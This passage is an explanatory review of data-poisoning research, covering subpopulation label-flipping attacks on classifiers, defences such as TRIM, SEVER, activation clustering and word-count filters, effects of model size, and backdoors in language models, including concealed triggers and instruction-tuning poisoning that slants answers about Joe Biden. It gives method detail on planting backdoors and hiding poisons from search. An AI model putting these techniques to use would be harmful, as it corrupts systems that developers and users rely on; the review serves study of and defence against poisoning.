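FeatureMatch better shows what happens when the attacker wants to target a particular group. It was usually less effective than ClusterMatch. On UCI Adult at α = 2, the worst five groups lost an average of 19.5 percentage points with FeatureMatch and 36.7 with ClusterMatch. The corresponding losses for the small UTKFace model were 19.2 and 33.5 points.

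On UCI Adult, the annotations were education, race and gender. At α = 2, two thirds of the training labels for Black women who had graduated from high school were wrong, but the classifier's accuracy on this group fell only from 91.4% to 76.7%.

With UTKFace, the annotations were race and age, and the hardest-hit group was people over 60 whom the dataset classes as Latino or Middle Eastern. Accuracy on them fell from 100% to 60%, compared with a drop of 15.2 percentage points for white people aged 30 to 45. The figure for the over-60s is probably based on very few photographs, because the worst group's drop was exactly 40 percentage points at all three poisoning rates, which is what two errors in five photographs would give.

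The UTKFace model takes only pixels as input, not the age and race annotations. An attack that uses those annotations can succeed only if the network has learned something related to them while training to classify gender. Jagielski and colleagues point out that learning this information is also a privacy risk.

More poison didn't always cause more damage. In the worst-hit UCI Adult group, FeatureMatch caused 46.7% target damage at α = 1 but only 25% at α = 2. The researchers attribute such reversals to neural network training, in which small changes to the data can lead to a different solution. When the loss had a simpler shape, more poison always caused more damage.

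The worst single result comes from the 2019 workshop paper, which used a smaller, balanced version of UCI Adult with 7,841 training records. The clean model correctly classified all 47 members of one ClusterMatch group. After the attacker added 78 flipped records, just under 1% of the training set, accuracy on that group fell to 7.74%. In another group, 10 flipped records lowered accuracy from 82% to 39%.

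### When the attacker guesses the wrong architecture

ClusterMatch depends on the surrogate model grouping inputs the way the developer's model does. To test a mismatch, Jagielski and colleagues built clusters with ResNet-50, a standard image network, and attacked VGG-16, another standard network and the large CIFAR-10 model in the table.

The average target damage in the worst five groups fell from 61.6% to 15.7% at α = 1, while the collateral damage stayed at 2% or below. The researchers conclude that the attack still works without knowledge of the architecture, but it lost about three quarters of its effect. The damage was also almost the same at α = 0.5 as at α = 2, which uses four times as many poisons. This suggests that the poisons did not cause all of the damage.

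Choosing targets from one group can make other attacks more effective too. Witches' Brew is a targeted attack that makes small changes to training images without altering their labels. In 24 attempts, each with 500 poisoned images and 30 targets, it made the model misclassify 7.2% of targets drawn at random from one class and 13.4% of targets drawn from a single ClusterMatch group. The second rate is apparently higher because similar targets are easier to attack together.

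This also suggests a way to attack a group when somebody else checks the labels. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) adapts an attack that uses correctly labeled images to target a whole species of bird. The attacker had 20 photographs of the species, and the researchers measured success on the remaining photographs. The method works only if the group's members look alike.

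### Why no algorithm can rule the attack out

Jagielski and colleagues call a learner locally dependent if it assigns each group the more common label among that group's training examples. They prove that an attacker can always defeat such a learner with a fairly small number of poisoned examples.

Their theorem assumes that a training set of n examples is divided into k groups that don't overlap. There is then always an attack that uses at most n/k poisoned examples and makes the learner less than 50% likely to keep its original answer on the target group. With 25,000 examples in 100 groups, that means at most 250 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set.

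In the proof, the attacker targets the smallest group. With 25,000 members split among 100 groups, the smallest has 250 or fewer. The attacker adds a copy of each member with its label flipped, so the group contains equal numbers of both labels and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. One more poisoned example would give the attacker's labels a majority.

When the groups differ in size, the attack can need far fewer poisons. If the training set has n examples and the smallest group makes up a share w of all inputs, 2wn poisons are enough with high probability. In the paper's example, the training set has 1,000 examples in five groups, and the smallest group makes up 1% of inputs. The general bound is 200 poisons, but 20 are enough with a probability above 99%.

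An attacker with a grudge against one airline may want to target a group other than the smallest. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any group. The attack uses about twice as many mislabeled examples as the group is expected to have in the training data, so larger groups require larger attacks.

The theorem depends on the assumption of local decisions, which holds for some simple methods, such as classifiers that copy the label of the nearest training examples. Feldman's work gives reasons to think the assumption also holds approximately for neural networks, but nobody has proved this in general.

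Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why the result may not hold in practice. The first is that real models don't make purely local decisions. At α = 2, wrong labels outnumber right ones two to one, so a locally dependent learner would get the entire group wrong. But no group in the full study fell to 0% accuracy, and some were hard to damage at all. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found a similarly wide spread in susceptibility on UCI Adult with stronger attacks.

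The airline example shows why a real detector might resist the poisoning. A locally dependent detector would classify a question about an airline's baggage rules using only training examples that mention that airline. A neural network can also learn from harmless questions about other airlines' baggage rules, which make it more likely to classify the question as harmless.

The other reason is that the theorem covers only algorithms that run without human help. A person can read a question about baggage and see that it is harmless, however many copies in the training set carry the label "harmful". The researchers suggest that developers keep a varied set of carefully labeled examples and use it to check each group for unusual errors. But the set must include enough members of the target group, so the developer has to anticipate which groups an attacker might choose. Reject On Negative Impact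 failed against focused spam attacks for the same reason.

### Four defences against the attack

Jagielski and colleagues also tested existing defences, including TRIM and SEVER, which were designed to stop attacks on overall accuracy. TRIM trains a model, discards the training examples with the highest loss, retrains on the rest, and repeats. SEVER works similarly, but looks for examples that pull the model's gradients in an unusual direction.

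The researchers gave both defences, TRIM and SEVER, the exact number of poisons, which a real developer wouldn't know. The results on the small UTKFace model were still inconsistent. At α = 2, TRIM reduced the target damage in one group from 48% to −2%, so the model did slightly better on that group than before the attack. TRIM reduced the damage in another group from 31% to 6%, but the damage in a third rose from 24% to 26%. With SEVER, the damage was between 17% and 18% in all four reported groups. On the IMDB reviews, TRIM made no difference to the small model and reduced the damage to the large one by only about 8%.

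TRIM discards the training examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that poisons don't fit the rest of the data. If the attack succeeds, the genuine examples in the targeted group can have a higher loss than the poisons. The researchers showed this with a small artificial dataset of three groups of 20 examples, adding 30 poisons to one group. A logistic regression classifier learned the wrong label for that group, so TRIM removed the group's genuine examples and strengthened the attack.

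The other two defences were designed to find backdoors. Activation clustering sorts the model's representations of the training examples into two clusters and treats one as poisoned. Spectral signatures scores each example by how far its representation differs from the others along the main direction of variation, and removes the highest-scoring examples. The researchers tried both defences on the most affected group for each model, at α = 1 for UTKFace and α = 2 for IMDB.

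| Classifier | Defence | Poisons found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UTKFace, small | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 18.8% |
| UTKFace, small | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2% | 29.0% |
| IMDB, large | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6% | 47.7% |
| IMDB, large | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6% | 51.7% |

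Activation clustering found every poison in the UTKFace data, but it removed a quarter of the training set, about 1,800 photographs, of which perhaps 40 were poisons. The model lost so many genuine examples that its accuracy on the target group barely recovered, and accuracy elsewhere fell by 3.8 percentage points.

On IMDB, spectral signatures did no better than chance. The defence caught 13.3% of the poisons, while removing a random 15% of the training set would catch about 15%. According to lecture slides from Northeastern University, where the researchers worked, spectral signatures works only when there is a lot of poisoned data. A subpopulation attack adds only a little, and its examples are natural, with nothing unusual except the label.

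Defences that look for unusual examples may also remove genuine members of small groups. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, studied this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where few waterbirds appear on land. They ran a subpopulation attack that added landbirds on land with the label "waterbird", at 2% of the training set. Mislabeled landbirds and real waterbirds on land are both exceptions for a model that relies on the background, because both have a land background and the label "waterbird".

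Just Train Twice, a method meant to help small groups, trains one model, finds the training examples that this model gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second. In tests, it picked out 94.6% of the real waterbirds on land, but also 98.2% of the poisons, so it would have strengthened the attack. In one experiment, a defence that removes outliers discarded so many genuine members of small groups that accuracy on the worst-served group fell from 55% to 41%.

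Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then combined a defence against poisoning with a method meant to help small groups. A defence strict enough to remove most of the poisons left too few genuine examples from the small groups for the second method to help. When they made the defence more lenient, enough poisons survived for the second method to amplify.

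## Which groups are easiest to poison, and whether model size matters

Some groups are much easier to poison than others, so an operator who has time to check only a few needs to know which are most vulnerable. Rose, Evans and Suya looked for properties that make a group vulnerable in *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022). They presented their results as an interactive demonstration and extended them a year later in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. All their experiments used linear support vector machines, which, like logistic regression, separate two labels with a straight boundary.

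### Groups at the edge and in the middle

The researchers began with artificial two-dimensional data so that they could plot every dataset. Each dataset had two clouds of points, one for each label. They varied the distance between the clouds' centres across 13 values and the share of points that got a random label across 11. With ten datasets for each combination, this made 1,430 datasets. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and treated the points with the negative label in each cluster as a target group.

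They measured the difficulty of an attack as

difficulty = |Sₚ| / |S_c|

Here |Sₚ| is the smallest number of poisons they found that made the model misclassify at least half the group, and |S_c| is the number of clean training examples. When they had required the model to misclassify the whole group, a few outliers often determined the result. They excluded groups in which the clean model already misclassified at least half the examples, leaving 12,317 groups.

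The attack was stronger than label flipping because the attacker could choose the position of each poison as well as its label. The attacker builds a target model, which misclassifies the group but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible. The attacker then adds poisons one at a time, each at the point where the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most. The number of poisons depends heavily on the choice of target model. For one group, the attack used 87 poisons with a good target model and 647 with a bad one.

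When the two clouds overlapped or many labels were random, almost every group was easy to poison. In one such dataset with 2,000 training points, even the hardest group took 70 poisons, a difficulty of 3.5%. In a dataset with well-separated clouds, the difficulty ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%. A classifier that works well is therefore harder to poison on average, but the difficulty varies much more between its groups.

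Much of this difference came from the group's position. Groups at the edge of a cloud of data points were easier to poison than groups in the middle, which had correctly labeled neighbours on all sides. One group in the middle needed more than 800 poisons.

Of the four possible predictors tested, only the loss difference correlated strongly with how hard a group was to poison. It measures how much worse the best target model fits the clean training data than the clean model does, and it is small when a model can get the group wrong without getting much else wrong. The other three predictors were the group's size, the clean model's accuracy on it, and the clean model's loss on it.

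Part of this correlation may come from the attack itself, since in theory the loss difference affects how fast the attack reaches its target model. But for most groups, the attack used close to the minimum number of poisons needed to produce any of the target models the researchers tried, so a better algorithm with the same targets wouldn't have helped much. An attacker with similar data could estimate the loss difference before sending any poisons, and an operator could estimate it for a list of groups and check the most exposed ones first.

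### Two groups of clerical workers

The researchers then attacked a balanced version of UCI Adult with 15,682 training records. They defined each group by up to three categories, such as job and education, and included only people who earned $50,000 or less. Across 2,736 groups, the loss difference was again a good predictor of how hard a group was to attack, but group size was not.

Two groups of women in clerical jobs differed only in the census category for relationship status. The attack on those listed as "not in family" had a difficulty of 0.07, or about 1,100 poisons, while the attack on those listed as "unmarried" had a difficulty of 0.02, or about 310 poisons. The clean model classified everyone in both groups correctly. The difference in group size is far too small to explain the gap. In the 2022 demonstration, which appears to show the same pair, the groups make up 1.3% and 1.1%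 of the training set.

If the model classified each group using only that group's own examples, as in the impossibility theorem of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker would need about one poison per clean member, so difficulty would depend mostly on group size. These two attacks instead took about 5.4 and 1.8 poisons per member. A linear model gives each category one weight, which also applies to people in that category who are outside the group. Their labels make the attack harder, by an amount that can't be determined from the group's size.

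In a more dramatic example from the demonstration, the attack on people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned training examples, while the attack on divorced craft and repair workers took 281. But the first group must be much larger, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of group size from other causes.

The researchers found one partial explanation in the labels of similar people. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, the attack tended to be easier when more people with the same characteristics earned over $50,000. By analogy, an attacker might find it easier to cause false alarms about a bank that criminals impersonate than about an airline that appears only in harmless questions. But difficulty varied widely even among groups where 20% to 30% of similar people were high earners.

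### Larger models in "Fragile Giants"

A linear model can't easily treat one group differently from the rest, but a larger network might be able to. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues tested this in *Fragile Giants* with 1,626 poisoning experiments. They call a learner δ-local if its predictions for any member of a group differ from its predictions for the whole group by at most δ. A learner with δ = 0 is the locally dependent learner in Jagielski and colleagues' theorem. Gupta and colleagues argue that δ shrinks as models grow, because earlier research found that larger networks memorise more unusual examples.

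They illustrated this with artificial points in 25 clusters. Poisoning one cluster barely moved the boundary of a logistic regression model, because nearby clusters with correct labels held it in place. But a neural network with two layers and 300 nodes bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster.

They then compared models on three real datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Task | Models | Groups |
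|---|---:|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 32,561 | Income above $50,000 | Logistic regression and five small networks with 10 to 375 nodes | 63, by ethnicity, gender and education |
| CivilComments | 269,037 | Toxic comments | BERT Tiny, Small and Medium, and DistilBERT | 32, by label and the identity mentioned |
| CelebA | 162,770 | Gender in photographs | ResNet18, 50 and 101, with 11 to 45 million parameters | 9, by age, hair and other features |

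The attacker flipped the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones. At α = 2, two thirds of the group's labels were wrong, as in the original study. Average target damage was 89% higher for the largest model than for the smallest on UCI Adult, 45% higher on CivilComments and 22% higher on CelebA. At α = 1, it was 82% higher on UCI Adult, 27% higher on CivilComments and no higher on CelebA.

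Most of the difference on CivilComments came from medium-sized groups. The figures below show average target damage in percentage points at α = 2.

| Comments in the group | BERT Tiny | BERT Small | BERT Medium | DistilBERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 200 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| 200 to 5,000 | 27.2 | 51.5 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Over 5,000 | 83.7 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 82.9 |

One of the medium-sized groups, 314 harmless comments that mention Buddhists, comes close to the airline example. Because the comments are harmless, target damage is a rise in the false positive rate. Flipping two thirds of the labels takes about 209 changes, less than 0.1% of the training set. The false positive rate rose by 2 points for BERT Tiny and 82 points for BERT Medium.

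### Does fitting groups separately explain the trend?

Gupta and colleagues never measured δ, so their evidence for the explanation is indirect. At α = 0.5, most of a group's labels are still correct, so a learner that treats each group separately should resist the attack. Consistent with this, the damage at that rate fell as models grew on CivilComments groups with more than 5,000 comments, from 28.3 points for BERT Tiny to 13.4 for DistilBERT. But on medium-sized groups at the same rate, it rose from 11.9 to 19.5 points, which the explanation doesn't predict.

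The results for the smallest groups also fit the memorisation explanation poorly. Memorisation should matter most for rare examples, yet poisoning did little damage to any model on these groups. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models didn't extend the wrong label to the rest of the group. If so, more memorisation doesn't always help a poisoner.

The models differ in more than size. The comparison on UCI Adult runs from logistic regression to networks with several layers, the largest of which has only 375 nodes. Unlike an ordinary BERT model, DistilBERT learned by imitating a larger model, and it suffered less damage than BERT Medium in the small and medium-sized groups. The three ResNets, which are the most alike in design, show the weakest trend. The original study by Jagielski and colleagues also found more damage in larger models, but two of its three comparisons changed how much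 of a network the developer retrained rather than its size.

Gupta and colleagues also didn't match the models' clean accuracy. They measured damage from each model's own starting point, so a more accurate model had more accuracy to lose. To show that this didn't fully explain the result, they compared accuracy after the attack. DistilBERT ended up below BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 CivilComments groups. This is weak support, because 32 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 21 heads about one time in 18. The evidence for a larger effect of model size on some medium-sized groups is stronger than the evidence for a general rule.

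### Conflicting results on group size

Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups suffered more damage, while Rose and colleagues found no clear link between a group's size and how hard it was to poison. These results are compatible because the studies held different things fixed. Gupta and colleagues always flipped the same share of a group, so larger groups received more poisons. In the largest CelebA group, α = 2 meant about 40,000 wrong labels, a quarter of the training set. Rose and colleagues counted how many poisons it took to reach the same damage.

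In CivilComments, group size is also confounded with the direction of the attack. All nine groups with more than 5,000 comments consist of harmless comments, so flipping their labels causes false alarms. Five of the seven groups with fewer than 200 comments consist of toxic ones, so flipping their labels makes the filter miss toxic comments. An insult aimed at Buddhists probably resembles thousands of other correctly labeled insults, which would protect that group however small it is.

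Whether smaller groups appear easier to poison can depend on how vulnerability is measured. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They relabeled a share of the positive images as "no finding", targeting one group of patients at a time, and used three scores to compare the harm to that group with the harm to patients overall. Two scores showed smaller groups to be clearly more vulnerable, with rank correlations between group size and vulnerability of −0.74 to −0.91. The third score, used in their main analysis, gave weak correlations in the other direction, 0.34 and 0.39, which could be due to chance. They preferred this score because it also identified other groups that an attack affected.

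By that score, boys and young men up to age 20 (3% of the training images) were the most vulnerable of the groups defined by both age and sex, and girls and young women of the same ages (2%) were the least. Women were more vulnerable than men to missed pneumonia with one network architecture and less vulnerable with two others. The most and least vulnerable age groups were the same with all three architectures, so some differences between groups carry over from one network to another.

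*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests that rare inputs are not necessarily safe from poisoning. Trucks made up about 3% of the training data for a vehicle classifier. Relabeling 48 training examples from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the whole set, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. But the attack targeted a whole class, so the model had no correctly labeled trucks elsewhere in the data to learn from. Overall accuracy also stayed at 87.6%, which is puzzling because misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered it by almost three points. The clean model may already have been poor at recognising trucks, or gains on other vehicles may have offset the loss.

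### Language models and recommender systems

The largest later comparison of model sizes, *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned 12 text-generating language models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught a model to mention something the attacker had chosen, such as Guatemala, whenever it performed one task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attack thus targeted every request for that task, and users didn't have to include a trigger. The chosen words appeared in less than 0.5% of outputs for other tasks on average.

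Across 864 combinations of model, task and attack, Sun and colleagues found almost no link between model size and attack success after controlling for the other factors (partial correlation 0.05). The task mattered much more. In the main comparison, the attack succeeded 39% of the time on poems (average input 3 words), 22% on stories expanded from a summary (35 words), and 12% on stories built from a list of facts (56 words). A longer input constrains the output more, which seems to leave less room for the planted words.

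The weak overall correlation may hide a trend within model families. On the poem task, the average success rate for the Qwen-2 models was 30.1% at 3 billion parameters, 37.1% at 7 billion, 52.2% at 14 billion and 47.6% at 32 billion. The larger model was also more vulnerable in the Qwen-3 and Llama pairs, but not in the Gemma-2 pair. Both models above 10 billion parameters were from Qwen-2, so the study can't separate the effect of large size from the effect of that family. The study also measured planted words in generated text, and a detector choosing between two labels may behave differently.

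Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, claim that larger models are more vulnerable, but their results don't consistently support this. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on data that included African American English prompts paired with toxic replies. When these poisoned examples made up 5% of the data, the toxicity score on such prompts was 23.8 for the smaller model and 35.1 for the larger. With a larger training set and a poisoning rate of 1.31%, the smaller model scored 66.1 and the larger 2.4. The larger model's score also fell from 16.6 to 1.5 when the number of poisoned examples rose from 50 to 100, so chance or some detail of training may explain much of the difference between the models.

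Research on other kinds of attack does not settle the question either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *(A)iSpy* (2026) reports a very effective subpopulation attack on a large image model, but its attacker controls the training software as well as the labels.

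An attack on one group can also be hard to confine to that group. *Spattack* (2025) studied recommender systems that use federated learning, in which users' devices train a shared model without handing over their data. The attacker wants to push recommendations to one group of users, such as older people, without changing everyone else's. When the researchers adapted attacks designed for all users, strengthening the effect on the target group also strengthened it on everyone else.

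How a developer trains a model may matter more than its size. Sun and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time on average with LoRA, but only 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They think full training dilutes the poison by spreading its effect over many more weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA. That could also explain the gap, because a higher rate lets each training step change the weights more. Scores on standard benchmarks were about the same with both methods, but the poison barely affects those scores, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

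## Backdoors in text models

A backdoor is a spurious association whose surface feature the attacker chooses. Subpopulation attacks target groups that already exist in ordinary data, but the trigger in a classic backdoor attack is a feature that almost nobody else would use.

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, planted such a trigger in film reviews. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time, on 10,000 examples to label reviews positive or negative. The attacker took negative reviews, inserted a fixed sentence unrelated to the reviewer's opinion, such as "I watched this 3D movie", at a random place in each, and changed their labels to "positive".

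With 100 poisoned reviews, or 1% of the training set, the model labeled 82.0% of negative test reviews as positive when they contained a five-word trigger sentence. A 15-word version raised the success rate to 95.5%. With 50 poisoned reviews, the rates were 57.5% and 78.4%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews never fell more than about one percentage point below the clean model's 84.5%.

The backdoor probably didn't cause all of these errors. The clean model misclassified about 15% of ordinary reviews, so it would have labeled some of the negative test reviews positive without any trigger, though Dai and Chen don't report how many.

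They imagine an attacker who wants to get spam past a filter or pass off a malicious review as positive. An attacker who has to type the trigger can affect only texts that they write or alter. They have little reason to get their own messages blocked, so this kind of backdoor is a poor way to cause false alarms.

### Rare triggers and common ones

In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) tried triggers made from characters, words and sentences. Their character trigger hides an invisible symbol, such as a zero-width space, inside a word, so that the model no longer recognises the word but a reader sees nothing odd. When they put it at the end of the text, it worked at least 99% of the time on three sets of reviews. Their word triggers included a fixed word and rare synonyms of words already in the text. For one of the sentence triggers, they changed a sentence to an unusual tense, so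 that "manages to be original" became "will have been managing to be original". This worked 97% of the time on Amazon reviews and almost always on the other two sets.

An unusual tense works well as a backdoor trigger because hardly any clean text contains it. When Chen and colleagues switched to the present perfect, which 44% of the IMDB reviews in their experiment already used, both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean reviews fell by about 10%. In a set of shorter reviews, where only 5.3% used that tense, the success rate fell by 0.5%. They found the same problem with common words, which are harder to spot than rare ones but also appear in clean texts, causing the model to misclassify them.

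Chen and colleagues count these misfires as a drawback of the attack, but misfires would be the goal for someone who wants a detector to block questions about an airline.

### Poisons that never mention the name

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses triggers that innocent people type, such as the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", so the attacker doesn't need to change the model's inputs. If a company uses the poisoned model to measure opinions of a product, customers supply the trigger when they write about it.

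The simplest version of the attack by Wallace and colleagues is label flipping. They wrote 50 negative sentences containing the trigger, labeled them "positive", and added them to the 67,439 training examples of a sentiment classifier. To test the attack, they replaced the main noun phrase in 100 other negative sentences with the trigger. The classifier labeled all 100 as positive. It did the same with two other triggers, including "this talentless actor". They note that the text attack by Jagielski and colleagues resembles this version.

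A developer who discovers the problem can search the training set for the film title and delete the poisons. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues rewrote the poisons so that they shared no words, or even pieces of words, with the trigger. They used the effect of a single training step as a guide:

θ′ = θ − η∇L_train(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η is the step size, and L_train is the loss on a training batch that includes the poison. The attacker then computes the loss of the updated model θ′ on sentences that contain the trigger and carry the wrong label. A low loss means training on the poison has pushed the model towards the mistake the attacker wants.

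The attacker starts with a negative sentence that contains the film title and replaces one word or word piece at a time. A gradient narrows the choice to 50 candidates, and the attacker keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. This continues until nothing from the title is left. The attacker doesn't know the developer's parameters, so the method averages over several models trained from different random starting points, though all with the same architecture.

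One of the final poisoned examples contained the phrase "a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time" and was labeled "positive". Fifty such examples made the classifier mislabel 49% of the negative sentences about the James Bond film, while accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. Hiding the name halved the attack's success rate, but it also meant that a search for the name would not find the poisoned examples.

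The poisons read strangely, so Wallace and colleagues tried to find them by ranking the 6,970 full sentences in the training set by how badly a language model predicted them. A person who read the top 622 would find only 18 of the 50 poisons, because real film critics also write unusual sentences. A second method worked better. It ranked the examples by how close the classifier's representation of each was to its representation of a misclassified test sentence, but a person would still have to read 1,555 examples to find 42 poisons. This method also requires the developer to know the trigger already.

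It isn't clear why these poisons work. Some ended up close to the film sentences in the model's representation, but many were farther from them than ordinary training examples, so closeness can't be the whole explanation.

### A hundred examples across many tasks

A language model that follows instructions gives a poisoner more targets, because the same model may sort reviews, detect toxic comments and translate. Developers train such models by instruction tuning, which uses examples of many tasks, each with a written instruction. They often collect these examples from the public. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether poisoned examples from a few tasks would also affect the model's behavior on other tasks.

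They trained models on ten datasets for detecting sentiment or toxicity, with about 500 examples from each, and spread 100 poisoned examples across five of them. They wanted the models to give the favourable answer, such as "positive" or "not toxic", whenever a text mentioned James Bond. They then tested the models on 13 tasks not included in training, using unfavourable texts with the name inserted.

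To choose the poisons, Wan and colleagues treated the model as if it were logistic regression. If a text contains the name *c* times and the model gives the text's label a probability *p*, the gradient for the name's weight is

−c(1 − p)

The arithmetic is the same as in the airline example, except that each mention of the name counts. A real attack that the detector already recognizes adds little to the gradient, but a harmless question that it scores at 0.05 would contribute −0.95 if labeled "harmful", and −1.90 if the name appeared twice. The best poisons therefore repeat the name and have labels that the detector wouldn't predict from the rest of the text.

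This is why wrong labels helped so much. With 100 mislabeled poisons, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of the test texts. An attacker who can't choose the labels has a harder job but can still do a lot of damage. When Wan and colleagues used only correctly labeled poisons, mostly texts that were barely favourable, the model misclassified 55.6% of the test texts, and using 400 of these poisons raised the figure only to 77.6%.

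Most of these experiments made the model too lenient. In one, Wan and colleagues did the reverse, making the name a sign of an unfavourable text, and the model misclassified 81% of the texts. This is closer to a false alarm, since many of their tasks ask whether a comment is abusive. But the paper gives only one overall figure for this test, so readers can't tell how often the model called a harmless comment toxic.

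They also tried to make a model fail at any task, including translation and summarising, when the input contained the trigger. The poisoned examples had to cover many tasks for this to work. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, inserting the trigger lowered the model's average score by 10.6 points, not much more than the 8.1-point drop for an unpoisoned model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, the drop was at least 42.9 points, and the poisoned model often output only one or two characters.

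The researchers suggest two defences, both of which depend on the model learning the poison more slowly than the real tasks. One is to stop training early. Training for two passes through the data instead of ten cut the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%. The other is to train briefly, remove the examples with the highest loss and start again. Removing 6.3% of the training set this way caught half of the poisoned examples and cut the success rate to 35.2%, but lowered accuracy by 3.0%.

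This filter's effectiveness depends heavily on when the developer applies it. After six passes the model had learned the poisons, so their loss was low, and the developer would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half of them. TRIM failed against subpopulation attacks for a similar reason. A developer also doesn't know whether the data contains poison, and filtering lowers accuracy either way.

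### Steering answers about a politician

A backdoor's trigger can be a topic rather than a particular phrase. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) taught a model to answer as if every question about Joe Biden ended with a request to be subtly negative about him. Users trigger the backdoor by asking about Biden, and they never see or type the request.

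To make the poisoned examples, the researchers had one language model write varied questions and tasks about Biden. They added the request for negativity to each, had another model answer, and then deleted the request, which left ordinary prompts with slanted answers. They put these into the roughly 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early open instruction-following model. The version in this experiment had 7 billion parameters.

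Poisoning 0.1% of the training set (52 examples) raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. Half as many poisoned examples raised it to 26%, and 520 raised it to only 44.5%. Yan and colleagues think the effect levelled off because some questions, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, are hard to answer negatively.

The effect hardly spread to other people. After the attack with 520 poisons, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36.0%. When the target was OpenAI, negative answers about it rose from 6% to 72%, and those about its rival DeepMind from 6.2% to 11.5%. The attack was weakest on abortion, where negative answers rose from 10% to 32%. The researchers suggest that the original model was trained on so much text about abortion that its answers on the topic were harder to change.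 Language models classified all these answers, so the percentages depend partly on which answers those models label negative.

The poisoning rate of 0.1% is misleading because only seven of Alpaca's original examples mentioned Biden. Relative to those seven, the 52 poisoned examples gave a poisoning rate of about 740%, well above the 200% at which Jagielski and colleagues' attacks on film reviews did the most damage.

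Yan and colleagues also tried having ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every training answer and removing those with low ratings. This almost completely stopped the negative answers about Biden, but it worked less well when the attacker wanted the model to praise him. In that case, the filter cut the number of poisoned examples from 520 to about 106, but it removed so much clean data that the poisoned share of the training set rose from 1% to 1.14%. Some of the difference may come from rating answers on accuracy, since a flattering answer can contain nothing false.

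### What a word count can find

If a backdoor is a spurious association, a developer should be able to detect it the same way as any other skewed word. He, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a filter on this idea in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*. They computed the z-score from the single-feature test for every word and label, using each label's share of the training set as the expected share. If a word's score was more than 18 standard deviations from the average, they discarded the training examples that contained it.

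They also scored grammatical patterns, because some attackers use sentence structure as a trigger. In one such attack, a program rewrites each poisoned text to begin with a subordinate clause. "It's a charming and often affecting journey" becomes "when he's charming, he's charming".

The results below are for the filter that combined words and grammar. SST-2 contains film reviews, and AG News contains news articles. The last column gives the success rate on the same altered texts for a model trained without poisoned data.

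| Dataset and trigger | Poisons missed | Clean examples discarded | Success without filter | Success with filter | Success on clean model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2, rare words | 0.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | 0.0% | 25.3% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| SST-2, sentence structure | 0.5% | 26.5% | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| AG News, rare words | 0.0% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
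| AG News, fixed sentence | 0.0% | 16.6% | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| AG News, sentence structure | 7.2% | 32.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

The filter completely removed the inserted words and sentences. It also worked when the trigger was a common word, though He et al. tested this only on SST-2 and one other dataset. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed, even though the filter also removed many clean examples.

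Triggers based on sentence structure were harder to filter out. On AG News, the filter found almost 93% of the poisons, yet the attack worked as well as before. The attacker had poisoned about 21,600 articles, or 20% of the training set, so around 1,550 poisons remained, which was enough for the attack to work.

Most of the experiments used this 20% rate, which makes triggers easy to detect. If both labels are equally common and a word always appears with the same one, its z-score is the square root of the number of examples that contain it. A word in 13,000 poisoned examples would score about 114, while the airline's name scores only 6.6. He and colleagues' cutoff would be about 18 even if ordinary words varied no more than chance predicts, and a word must appear in at least 324 examples to reach that score. Their filter would therefore miss the airline's name, although the single-feature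 test, with its threshold of 5, would flag it.

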